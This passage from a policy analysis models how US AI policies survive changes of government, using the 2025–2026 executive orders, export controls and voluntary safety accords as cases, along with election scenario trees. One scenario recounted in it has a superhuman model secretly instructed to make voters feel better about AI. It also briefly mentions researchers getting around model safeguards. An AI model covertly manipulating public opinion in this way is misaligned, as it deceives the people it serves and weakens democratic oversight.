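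Order 14110 was by far the broadest of these policies, and its revocation was easy to predict. The Washington Examiner's *Feds' approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration* quotes the 2024 Republican platform's promise to repeal it and Trump's 2023 promise to cancel it "on day one".

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In a second order three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The Biden White House had reported in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than 100 actions required by order 14110, all on schedule.

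| Part of the order | Progress by January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs | Commerce had collected reports and proposed a permanent rule | Ended |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Commerce had proposed a rule | Stalled |
| Civil rights and worker protection guidance | Agencies had published several documents | Mostly dropped |
| NIST guidance on generative AI | NIST had published it in July 2024 | Stayed available |
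| Shared computing for researchers | A pilot had begun in January 2024 | Continued |
| Government testing of advanced models | The AI Safety Institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued under a new name |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | The budget office had issued two memos | Returned in two new memos |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | The White House had published a framework | Trump ordered a new version, which missed its 90-day deadline |
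| Hiring AI specialists | Agencies had hired more than 200 | Many left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and a new hiring scheme followed |

Of the nine parts, two continued, four returned in some form, and three ended, stalled or mostly disappeared. Two of the four that returned came back late or after serious losses. The last three included the only two parts that would have put new legal duties on AI developers and cloud companies. The surviving parts mostly concerned the government's own work, such as testing, research and hiring, which costs industry little and is useful to either party.

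The small screen at the start of this report treats "testing" and "licensing" as separate goals. Testing survived a hostile president under a new name, while the nearest thing to licensing did not survive. A single transition is weak evidence, but it suggests giving the two goals different in-force probabilities even when both rest on the same executive order.

The fate of the AI Safety Institute was harder to foresee. The Washington Examiner article, from late 2024, reported that the institute might not survive the order's repeal, and that Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM had asked Congress to make the institute permanent. Congress did not, but the institute survived. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and foreign models. It continued to test models, including those of the Chinese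 company DeepSeek.

This counts as survival under the definition Lewis used for agencies, because the institute kept its place inside NIST and most of its functions. Its authority has since shrunk in one important area. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling, and NIST is only one of the bodies consulted.

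### What twelve cases can support

The table excludes the reporting rule, which was never in force, leaving 12 policies. It shows how many of their texts lasted through the new president's first year and applies Laplace's rule of succession to that count. The last column gives each policy one point if it mostly kept its function, half a point if it partly did, and zero otherwise.

| Instrument | Text survived one year | Smoothed estimate | Function score |
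|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 1 of 1 | 67% | 1 of 1 |
| Executive order | 2 of 4 | 50% | 2.5 of 4 |
| Guidance | 2 of 4 | 50% | 2.5 of 4 |
| Final regulation | 2 of 2 | 75% | 0.5 of 2 |
| Agency | 1 of 1 | 67% | 1 of 1 |
| All | 8 of 12 | 64% | 7.5 of 12 |

The totals for formal and effective survival are close, but they come from different policies. Regulations did best on formal survival and worst on effective survival. The 2020 guidance memo kept its text but did almost nothing, while the 2024 guidance memo on agency use lost its text but kept most of its function. A screen that used formal survival to estimate effective survival would have got the total about right by coincidence, but misjudged many individual policies.

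These percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts. Two of the four executive orders survived, which gives a 95% range of about 15% to 85% by the same method used for presidential elections. That range is too narrow because the four cases are not independent. Biden kept both orders he inherited, and Trump revoked both that he inherited. Counting each transition as a single case gives one survival out of two and widens the range to about 9% to 91%.

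Revoking order 14110 led directly to the replacement of both 2024 memos, so one decision accounts for three of the four texts that ended. The revocation also removed the main basis for the proposed reporting rule.

The scoring involves a good deal of judgement too. Treating the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as a termination, and the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule as a repeal, would lower the number of surviving policies from 8 to 6 out of 12. The list also omits many minor policies that nobody bothered to end, which probably makes AI policy look less durable than it is.

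The record is more useful as a check on the general estimates. Lowande and Poznansky's figures imply that an average executive order has about a 15.5% chance of being revoked in the next term if the presidency changes party. If that chance had applied independently to each of Biden's two orders, the chance of Trump revoking both would have been only about 2%. That he did revoke both is decent evidence that prominent AI orders belong with contested orders, which we earlier estimated have a 10 to 50% chance of surviving a full term. It is not proof, because orders became prominent partly through the fight over them.

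The best predictor of what would happen to a single policy may have been what the incoming party had said about it. The Republicans had promised to revoke Executive Order 14110, and they did. The Democrats had made no similar promise about Trump's AI orders in 2020, when AI was a minor issue. A planner can check party platforms in an afternoon, and for order 14110 they would have given a far better forecast than any average across policies.

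### Changes of course under one president

Some of the largest changes in US AI policy came between January 2025 and December 2026, while the same president was in office and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. The estimates above all treat a change of party as the main danger.

At first the Trump administration showed little interest in the safety of advanced models. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recalls Vice President JD Vance telling an international summit in early 2025, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that again called for cutting burdensome regulation, and in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, treats these steps as a single deregulatory policy that lasted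 until 2026.

Policy on chip exports had already been less steady. In April 2025 the administration required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban. It reversed the decision in July and then agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The October 2022 controls stayed in force throughout, but in practice the limits on sales to China tightened and then loosened within nine months.

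The larger shift followed a jump in AI's hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. By late May the White House had drafted an order on testing such models and invited AI executives to the signing. It then abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

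On 2 June, Trump signed a text very similar to the draft as executive order 14409. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and the final order reduced this to up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult.

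The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three main steps:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them.
- The NSA's director uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models".
- Developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model before others.

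Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Even so, the order was a drastic change, as Cameron (2026) wrote in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. About sixteen months earlier, Trump had cancelled an order that made companies share safety information about their largest models.

### Eighteen days of export controls

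The administration went much further ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5 was the version with safeguards for the general public. According to Mayer Brown, press reports said another US company had prompted the letter by warning officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

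The restriction covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and existing export regulations. Mayer Brown calls this reading of them novel because Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

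The controls did not last long:

- On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5.
- On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation, which cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.
- On 1 July customers regained access to Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

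The change also affected OpenAI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Yicai article adds that officials approved those partners one by one.

The most useful detail for a planner is that a president who had just ruled out mandatory licensing in one AI policy was able to impose a licence using a general law from his first term. A screen that lists only AI policies would miss general powers like this one, which can make a goal achievable even when Congress has passed nothing. However, a government can drop the resulting policy as quickly as it adopted it.

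### From a secret framework to a voluntary accord

The testing framework that order 14409 required was due on 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials discussed the framework with AI companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan exempted open models, which anyone can download and modify. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

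Secrecy makes it very hard to measure whether a policy survives in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. If a later government raised the threshold until no model met it, outsiders would see no change in the order.

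On 29 September the administration added an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to oversee them, outside audits, and reviews by a committee of independent board members. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the agreement had no means of enforcement and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

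Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and that it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. That arrangement does not require the next president to keep the task force.

In the most recent federal action, on 3 December 2026, the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines for the September promises. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.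 The agreement remains voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### What a model based on party would have missed

A model that tracked only party control would have predicted no change from January 2025 to December 2026. It would have missed the June order, the adoption of the export controls, their withdrawal within three weeks, and the accord.

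It would have done better on the form that policy took. Trump acted through executive orders, agency letters and voluntary agreements, and kept opposing legislation. The June order begins by repeating the administration's objections to burdensome regulation. Apart from those 18 days in June, a planner who expected a Republican president to avoid new legal duties for AI companies would have been right. But it would have been a mistake to infer from this that the government would leave advanced models alone.

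Some people saw that this could happen. Dean Ball, who later worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, argued in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay that Republicans might take major AI risks seriously if someone presented them as a narrow technical problem, separate from progressive causes. He explicitly did not predict that they would, but the administration's eventual focus on cyberattacks fits his argument well. Whittlestone suggested that a striking new capability or a high-profile failure could revive governments' interest, and advised having proposals ready for that moment.

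One way to include this in a screen is to estimate separately how a government would act with and without such a shock:

chance that a government adopts a policy = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀

Here q is the chance of a shock, meaning a serious incident or a sudden jump in capability, during the government's term. The chance of adoption is a₁ if there is a shock and a₀ if there is not. Suppose a government opposed to regulation has a 5% chance of adopting a testing requirement without a shock and a 60% chance after one. If the chance of a shock is 50%, the chance of adoption is 32.5%. A planner who looked only at the party's usual position would estimate 5%. These inputs are invented, and a₁ is especially hard to estimate because there have been so few shocks.

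The value of q should differ between the columns of the screen. Shocks are more likely when AI advances quickly or is hard to control, so political support for strict measures may be greatest in the futures where they are most needed. That would favour goals such as licensing or a halt, which look hopeless under current politics. But a shock severe enough to change government policy might also do irreversible harm, and the new policy could lapse once attention faded.

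Survival estimates need a similar correction. A policy that one official can withdraw by letter may be at very high risk even under a friendly government. The export controls, which lasted 18 days, are an extreme case, and averaging them into a yearly hazard would give a meaningless number. A planner could instead ask what would make the present government drop a policy, such as lobbying by a large company or a successful safety review, and test a range of probabilities.

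A policy that both parties accept can also become outdated as technology advances. In 2024 the House of Representatives set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, whose report was meant to guide future legislation. According to Duball, the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September 2026 that advances in the technology and a lack of consensus had made the task force's proposals obsolete. The proposals were less than two years old, and Johnson had been speaker the whole time.

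## Adding election branches to a scenario tree

What happened to US AI policies in 2025 and 2026 depended on who took office, what they had promised, and how AI developed in the meantime. A scenario tree separates these factors, which an average survival rate combines. The tree starts in the present, branches wherever events could go more than one way, and gives each path a probability.

### Building the tree

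A planner can add elections to a screen in five steps:

1. Mark the date by which the goal must be in force, and every date before then when power could change hands. A goal for 2030 has to get past one possible handover of the presidency, in January 2029, and the new Congress elected with it.
2. Give each election result a probability, using base rates, market odds or both. If there are several elections, the later probabilities should depend on the earlier results.
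3. On each path, estimate the chance that a government adopts the goal, and the chance that the goal then survives until the date.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path.
5. Add up the results for all the paths.

For goal x in capability scenario s, this gives:

adjusted score = f(x, s) × Σ p(b | s) × a(x, b, s) × S(x, b, s)

The sum runs over every path b. The term p(b | s) is the chance of that path in scenario s, a(x, b, s) is the chance that the goal is adopted on that path, and S(x, b, s) is the chance that it survives once adopted. The original score, f(x, s), was based on the assumption that the goal was in place, so the adjusted score replaces it in the same cell of the screen.

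The formula gives no credit to a goal that is not in force. This slightly undervalues, say, a testing body that closes in 2029, because other agencies could still use its methods.

Adding up the paths also means using expected value within each cell. Planners who prefer minimax regret can keep each result as a separate column, though this multiplies the number of cells to fill.

### An executive order or a statute?

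Suppose a planner wants the government to be testing advanced AI models under a formal requirement in 2030. The requirement could come in early 2027 as an executive order or a statute. There is a 0.6 chance that the presidency changes party in January 2029. All numbers in this example are illustrative, although 0.6 is close to the earlier estimate of 58%.

| | Probability | Order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
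| Survives to 2030 if the same party wins | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Survives to 2030 if the other party wins | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| In-force probability | | 0.66 | 0.928 |
| Chance of adoption | | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of being in place in 2030 | | **0.33** | 0.19 |

The probability that the order is in force is 0.66 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5), and the probability that the statute is in force is 0.928 (0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.9). Adoption comes before the election, so the probability of adoption is the same on both paths.

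The statute is much more durable, but the order still comes out higher, 0.33 to 0.19, because it is much easier to adopt. In the small screen, testing scored 5 in the cell with AGI in about five years and intermediate alignment difficulty. The adjusted score would be about 1.7 as an order and 0.9 as a statute.

The statute wins only if:

statute's adoption chance / order's adoption chance > order's in-force probability / statute's in-force probability

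The right-hand side is 0.66 / 0.928, or 0.71. If the order has a 0.5 chance of adoption, the statute needs at least a 0.36 chance.

The threshold changes only slightly with the election odds. It is 76% if the chance of a change of party is 46%, and 67% if the chance is 70%. If the planner knew who would win, it would be 93% for the same party and 56% for the other. In the example, the statute's adoption chance is only 40% of the order's, which is below all four thresholds, so the order is the better choice whoever wins, and better election forecasts would not change that.

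The 0.5 used for the order's survival under a hostile president is the top of the range suggested earlier for a contested order. At 0.1, the order would still win, but only by 0.21 to 0.19.

A more serious problem is that the order and the statute may not have the same effect. A president can't create new legal duties for companies without existing authority, and Trump's June 2026 order on testing is voluntary for developers. If a voluntary order provided half the benefit of a binding statute, its total would be about 0.17 and the statute would score higher. The planner would then need to know how well voluntary testing works, which an election forecast can't provide.

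The planner can also pursue both. If the two attempts are independent on each branch, there is a 45% chance that at least one measure is in place in 2030. In practice they may not be independent, because an order might make a statute easier to pass by showing that testing works, or harder to pass by making a statute look unnecessary.

### Danger before the handover

The example assumes that the requirement matters only in 2030. If the critical period, when the danger is greatest, could come sooner, the planner should weight each date by its probability:

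in-force probability = Σ w(t) × S(x, t)

Here w(t) is the chance that the critical period falls at time t, and S(x, t) is the chance that the policy is in force then, averaged over the election results.

Suppose half the probability falls before January 2029, and the order has a 0.95 chance of surviving until then and the statute 0.98. The other half falls in 2030, when the order's chance is still 0.66 and the statute's 0.928. The order's in-force probability rises to 0.805 and the statute's to 0.954. The threshold is now 84%, because the statute's main advantage, surviving a hostile president, matters in only half the cases.

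Giving half the probability to the period before the handover is not extreme. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research and development. The interviewer then asks about the decision a president will face "in 2028 or 2029", a period that could include two presidents from different parties.

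The calculation still favors the statute because it assumes that both instruments take effect immediately. If the early half of the probability is instead spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, and the statute takes effect a year after the order, the statute misses a quarter of the total probability and its in-force probability drops to 0.709. To compensate, it would have to be 14% more likely than the order to be adopted, which seems very unlikely for a contested measure.

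### AI can change the election

The chance that party control changes may depend on how AI develops. McGuire predicts that AI will dominate the 2028 election because its capabilities, which have only recently begun to affect daily life, are advancing rapidly. *The End of Work?* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, similarly predicts that, barring a war with China over Taiwan, AI will be the central issue if it automates most office tasks within 18 months or if people increasingly feel that self-improving systems are slipping out of human control.

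Branch probabilities should therefore differ between the columns of a screen. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the chance of a change of party is 0.7 with fast progress and 0.5 with slow. The average chance is still 0.6, but if the testing requirement matters by 2030 only when progress is fast, the planner should use 0.7. The probability that the order is in force then falls from 0.66 to 0.62.

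It is less clear that fast progress would hurt the governing party. In a fictional scenario from the policy group New Consensus, AI job losses surge in 2028 and a viral speech starts a movement to make the person who gave it president. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the governing party recovers instead. The vice president is trailing badly in March 2028, when AI is voters' top concern and most of them want it to stop. Then the United States and China make a peace deal, the government releases more information, and by September the vice president is five points ahead.

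That ending includes another way AI could affect an election. In May the government releases a superhuman model with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. Base rates from past elections don't account for this kind of influence.

Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that politics would be hard to forecast if AI brought growth without jobs. Past elections are a poor guide to a boom in which many voters lose their jobs. For fast scenarios, widening the range of branch probabilities is therefore probably better than moving the central estimate. If the probability of a change of party ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability that the order is in force is between 0.58 and 0.78.

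AI progress could also change what the winner does. If an alarming incident raised the order's chance of surviving a president of the other party from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability that it stays in force would be 0.83, even with a 0.7 chance that the presidency changes party. This effect is much larger than the drop from 0.66 to 0.62. A planner with limited time should consider how a new government would react to such an incident before refining the election odds.

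Elections can affect AI in turn. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it. A president who agreed to such a delay would move the world from one column of the screen to another. The tree should therefore list events in date order, and each event's probability should depend on all the earlier events on its path.

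### A party label does not settle AI policy

The order-against-statute example treats all presidents of the same party alike, but the leading candidates for 2028 differ widely on AI. The table shows how a commenter in an online debate about the 2028 primaries described five of them in 2026, along with the betting exchange Kalshi's odds of each becoming president.

| Candidate | Odds | Record on AI, according to the commenter |
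|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (Republican) | 22% | Expects AI to be very important but has tended to dismiss safety concerns |
| Marco Rubio (Republican) | 13% | Has said almost nothing about AI, but takes a hard line on China |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | 13% | Calls AI a bubble, but proposes to ban new data centres until Congress passes a long list of laws |
| Jon Ossoff (Democrat) | 11% | Has pressed for mandatory screening of DNA orders to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons |
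| Gavin Newsom (Democrat) | 9% | Vetoed California's 2024 AI safety bill, then signed a weaker one in 2025 |

These odds are already dated, and Vance might not run. But the three Democrats have such different records that a planner could not infer much about the future of a testing requirement just from knowing that a Democrat will win.

Opposition to AI also crosses party lines. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* describes right-wing figures such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson making much the same case against the technology companies as progressive politicians. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts anti-AI candidates in both parties. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, sees Democrats, Republicans and technology companies converging on the idea of giving the public a stake in AI wealth. A scenario tree might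 not need a party branch for a goal with that much support.

A planner can include primaries by splitting each party's survival probability by nominee. The order's 0.5 chance of surviving under the other party could be an average of 0.8 under one possible nominee and 0.2 under another, each equally likely. The order's overall probability of being in force would rise to 0.84 if the first nominee won the primary and fall to 0.48 if the second did. That 0.36 difference is almost as large as the 0.4 gap between the two parties in the original example.

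Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, reasons similarly but without the numbers. A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute found three times as much concern as excitement about AI, with negligible differences between the parties. Herd therefore expects every general election candidate to sound cautious, whatever they think. The real choice would come in the primaries, since neither party will have a sitting president running. Because a president can do a lot about AI without Congress, Herd wants people who worry about AI to work through 2027 on finding or persuading candidates.

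Several commenters disagreed. One argued that voters care too little about AI for it to decide many primary votes, citing a poll in which 51% saw no difference between the parties on AI or did not care, compared with around 20% on immigration and crime. The commenter also thought that party elites might effectively choose the nominees. Herd conceded that the argument should have been more conditional, but replied that public opinion can shift very quickly, as it did just before the COVID lockdowns.

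Another commenter feared that candidates who talked about AI safety would use it to attack the other party and turn it into a partisan issue. Herd answered that primary candidates mostly attack members of their own party, and that advocates could keep the issue balanced by focusing on conservatives. The point about primaries is only partly reassuring, because the winners then spend months attacking each other in the general election.

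A third commenter called the plan "strictly worse" than political action now, such as lobbying to make companies liable for harm. Whether that is right depends largely on timing. If there is a 50% chance that the critical period falls before January 2029, the next president can help in at most half of the cases. Herd cites *AI 2040* in placing much of the probability in the 2029–2033 presidential term, but Kokotajlo's own median estimate for when AI research will be automated is just before that term begins.

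The commenter who listed the candidates made the most useful correction, and Herd agreed with it. Persuading a front-runner looked more promising than finding a new candidate, because prediction markets gave at least an 80% chance that the next president would be one of 10 to 20 known contenders.

A new president could also weaken the June 2026 order without changing its text, by appointing an NSA director who sets a higher threshold. A tree that branches only on party would leave out this possibility.

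### Changing the plan after an election

So far, the planner has chosen a goal and kept to it whatever happened. In reality, a planner can wait for the result and then push for whatever suits the new government. The gain from being able to switch is:

value of flexibility = Σ p(b) × max V(x, b) − max Σ p(b) × V(x, b)

V(x, b) is the value of goal x on path b. The first term uses the best goal on each path, and the second uses a single goal chosen in advance.

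Suppose nobody adopts a testing requirement before 2029, and supporters have drafted two versions of a bill. One presents testing as a national security measure, and the other as protection for workers and consumers. The table gives made-up probabilities that each version becomes law in 2029.

| Draft | Same party wins (0.4) | Other party wins (0.6) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
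| Workers and consumers | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Whichever suits the winner | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.36** |

Having both drafts ready raises the chance of a law by 10 percentage points over the better single draft, and probably costs much less than a second campaign. The gain disappears if one draft is better whoever wins, or if supporters have attacked one party so often that its officials won't listen to them.

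Some groups already write plans for governments that have not been elected yet. The *Mission for America*, an economic plan from New Consensus, is for the president and Congress that take office in 2029. It is mainly about clean energy and industry, but an AI bill could also be prepared before the election.

*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) bases a plan on the electoral calendar. Writing early in 2026, Leicht expected little legislation before the midterms, because Democrats in Congress could campaign on AI and get a better deal later. A brief window for legislation would open in 2027, when fewer lawmakers would be content to do nothing. It would close around the end of that year, as presidential candidates began using AI to stand out from rivals in their own parties and lost interest in compromise.

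Leicht advised using 2026 to prepare proposals for this window and to tie them to issues that voters already care about. A child safety bill, for example, could include tests for deception and sycophancy, which are also problems in more advanced systems. Lawmakers could easily drop a separate section on frontier safety during negotiations.

The chance of adoption in the tree therefore depends on the date. If 0.15 of the statute's 0.2 chance comes from the 2027 window, a planner who reaches 2028 without a law should lower the chance to about 0.06 (0.05 / 0.85). It would then make sense to put more work into the order, or into drafts for 2029.

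The midterm results both help and hurt Leicht's forecast. Leicht thought narrow majorities would let a few ambitious politicians block a bill during the primaries, but the Democrats will have at least 260 House seats, so a few defections there should matter less. They will still be four votes short of the 60 they usually need in the Senate. Leicht also expected Trump to sign a bipartisan bill because a veto could embarrass Vance as a presidential candidate. That argument is weaker if Vance does not run, and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation in September.

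A forum post from early 2025 offered people working on AI safety a simpler conditional plan. It recommended focusing on the Trump administration and right-leaning elites, because AGI might well arrive during Trump's term, but not alienating the left, in case AI took longer. It gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026, 20% for the Senate and 50% for the presidency in 2028. The Democrats have now won both chambers, so anyone who alienated the left may have little support in the new majority.

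### Elections in AI 2027 and AI 2040

Neither of the AI Futures Project's two well-known scenarios branches on an election, though both include the 2028 campaign.

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when a committee overseeing the leading AI company decides whether to slow down. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The committee later includes the president, other officials and technology executives, and it gives both parties the same access to its AI during the campaign. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, seven months before the election. In the other ending, the story from mid-2028 onward does not mention an election.

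This is reasonable for such a fast scenario. If the decisive events are over by the summer of 2028, a November election comes too late to affect a testing requirement, and a planner can leave the election branch out of that column. But the slowdown ending doesn't explore a different election result. The vice president's opponent wants Congress to control the AI instead of the committee, so that result could have changed who held power afterwards.

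In *AI 2040*, the election comes before the most important decision. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 campaign, and the candidates have five plans to choose from:

- Plan A: an international agreement to slow down, with verification
- Plan B: a US-led coalition against China
- Plan C: strong safety regulation that uses up the American lead
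- Plan D: a race to superintelligence with light rules
- Plan S: a global moratorium

The scenario follows Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) likewise calls it a wish list. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors know that the politics are hard, with Congress in gridlock.

The five plans could make better branches than the two parties, because they separate candidates by what they would do about AI. A testing requirement would probably fit well with Plans A, B and C, struggle under Plan D, and matter much less under Plan S. But past elections provide no base rates for plans like these, so a planner would have to rely on judgement and candidates' statements.

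One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked for a list of the scenario's political assumptions. The scenario seemed to assume that by 2028 political leaders would link AI safety to competition with China, although many politicians treat them as separate issues. The reader also said the scenario lacked a branch in which the government takes over the AI companies. A takeover may be more likely than it sounds if candidates compete to offer the most drastic response to an unpopular technology.

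Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. A president who won an election still could not carry out Plan A alone, because Congress controls spending, courts would hear claims from the companies, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

Friedman reports that the authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. The authors also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the chance of an agreement by the chance that it avoids this gives only about a 2 to 10% chance that the world gets such an agreement and that it is still working well a decade later.

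A 48% risk over ten years equals a constant hazard of about 6.5% a year, nearly four times the average for the American executive agreements Nyarko studied. That seems plausible for a deal between rivals over a technology this important, and a change of government is only one way it could fail. Friedman would start with narrower obligations and limited inspections, backed by domestic legislation that could survive a change of leadership.

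## Testing whether a policy would survive the other party

Survival rates for statutes, orders and agencies are averages, but a planner usually has one policy in mind. The CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) were both subsidy laws from 2022, yet the CHIPS Act did far better in 2025. In a durability test, the planner looks for signs of such differences in advance by checking how much support the policy has in the other party and who would fight to keep it, then adjusts the average survival rate up or down.

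### Five items to score

A planner should first write down who could end the policy. For an executive order that is the next president, while for a state law it may be Congress. The "other party" is the one that did not sponsor the policy. If both parties sponsored it, the planner can run the test once for each.

Each item in the table earns 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total out of 10. The cut-offs are a proposal, and no study has tested them.

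| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and sponsors | Almost no support from the other party | Sponsors from both parties, or at least a fifth of the other party's votes | Most members of each party voted for it |
| States | No state has a similar law, or only states run by one party do | At least one state run by each party has one | At least three states run by each party have one |
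| Voters | Most of either party's voters oppose it | Both parties' voters share the concern, but support for the policy itself is unclear | Most of each party's voters support it after hearing the costs |
| Organised groups | No organised group would lose from repeal | Some would lose, but they are weak or close to only one party | Groups with influence in each party would lose |
| Inheritance exercise | Most participants would end it or stop enforcing it | Participants are split, or would keep only part of it | Most would keep it working |

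The inheritance exercise takes the most work. A planner recruits perhaps eight people from the other party who have worked in Congress, federal agencies or campaigns, and gives them a short description of the policy, its budget and its legal basis. Each person imagines inheriting the policy and writes down, without conferring, whether they would keep it, amend it, cut its funding, stop enforcing it or end it. They also say what change would persuade them to keep it.

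Half the participants get a version that names the policy's sponsors, and half get one that does not. If the named version does much worse, the policy's association with its sponsors is part of the problem. With four people in each half, only a large difference would be informative.

When an item does not apply, the planner can leave it out and rescale:

score = 10 × points earned / points available

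### Turning the score into a survival estimate

The score can adjust the average survival rate for the instrument:

m = 2^((5 − score) / 2)

adjusted survival = S^m

S is the average chance that this kind of policy survives a four-year term under the other party, and m multiplies the policy's hazard. The hazard halves with every two-point rise in the score and is average at a score of 5, so a score of 0 gives 5.7 times the average hazard and a score of 10 gives 0.18 times. These two multipliers are close to the largest effects in the historical data. Lewis's coefficients imply nearly five times the usual hazard for an agency in the worst political position, and Berry and colleagues found an 80% lower risk for programmes whose founding party had gained ten points of seats.

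| Score | Hazard multiplier | Programme created by statute | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 78% | 52% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 72% |
| 5 | 1 | 94% | 85% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 97% | 92% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 98% | 96% |

The starting figure has to be the average for the instrument, as in the row for a score of 5. The 10 to 50% range suggested earlier for contested orders already reflects the other party's hostility, so adjusting it would count that hostility twice.

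CHIPS and the IRA allow a rough check. Based on information available in early 2025, CHIPS earns 1 point for votes, 2 for organised groups and 1 for inheritance, because Donald Trump wanted to end it and some Republican senators did not. The IRA earns 0, 2 and 0 on the same items. Leaving out the other two items, CHIPS scores 6.7 and the IRA 3.3, which gives survival rates of 97% and 90%.

The order is right, but 90% is much too high for a law that lost many of its main subsidies within months. The averages come largely from policies that nobody had campaigned against. If the other party's leaders have promised to end a policy, a planner should treat the adjusted figure as an upper limit.

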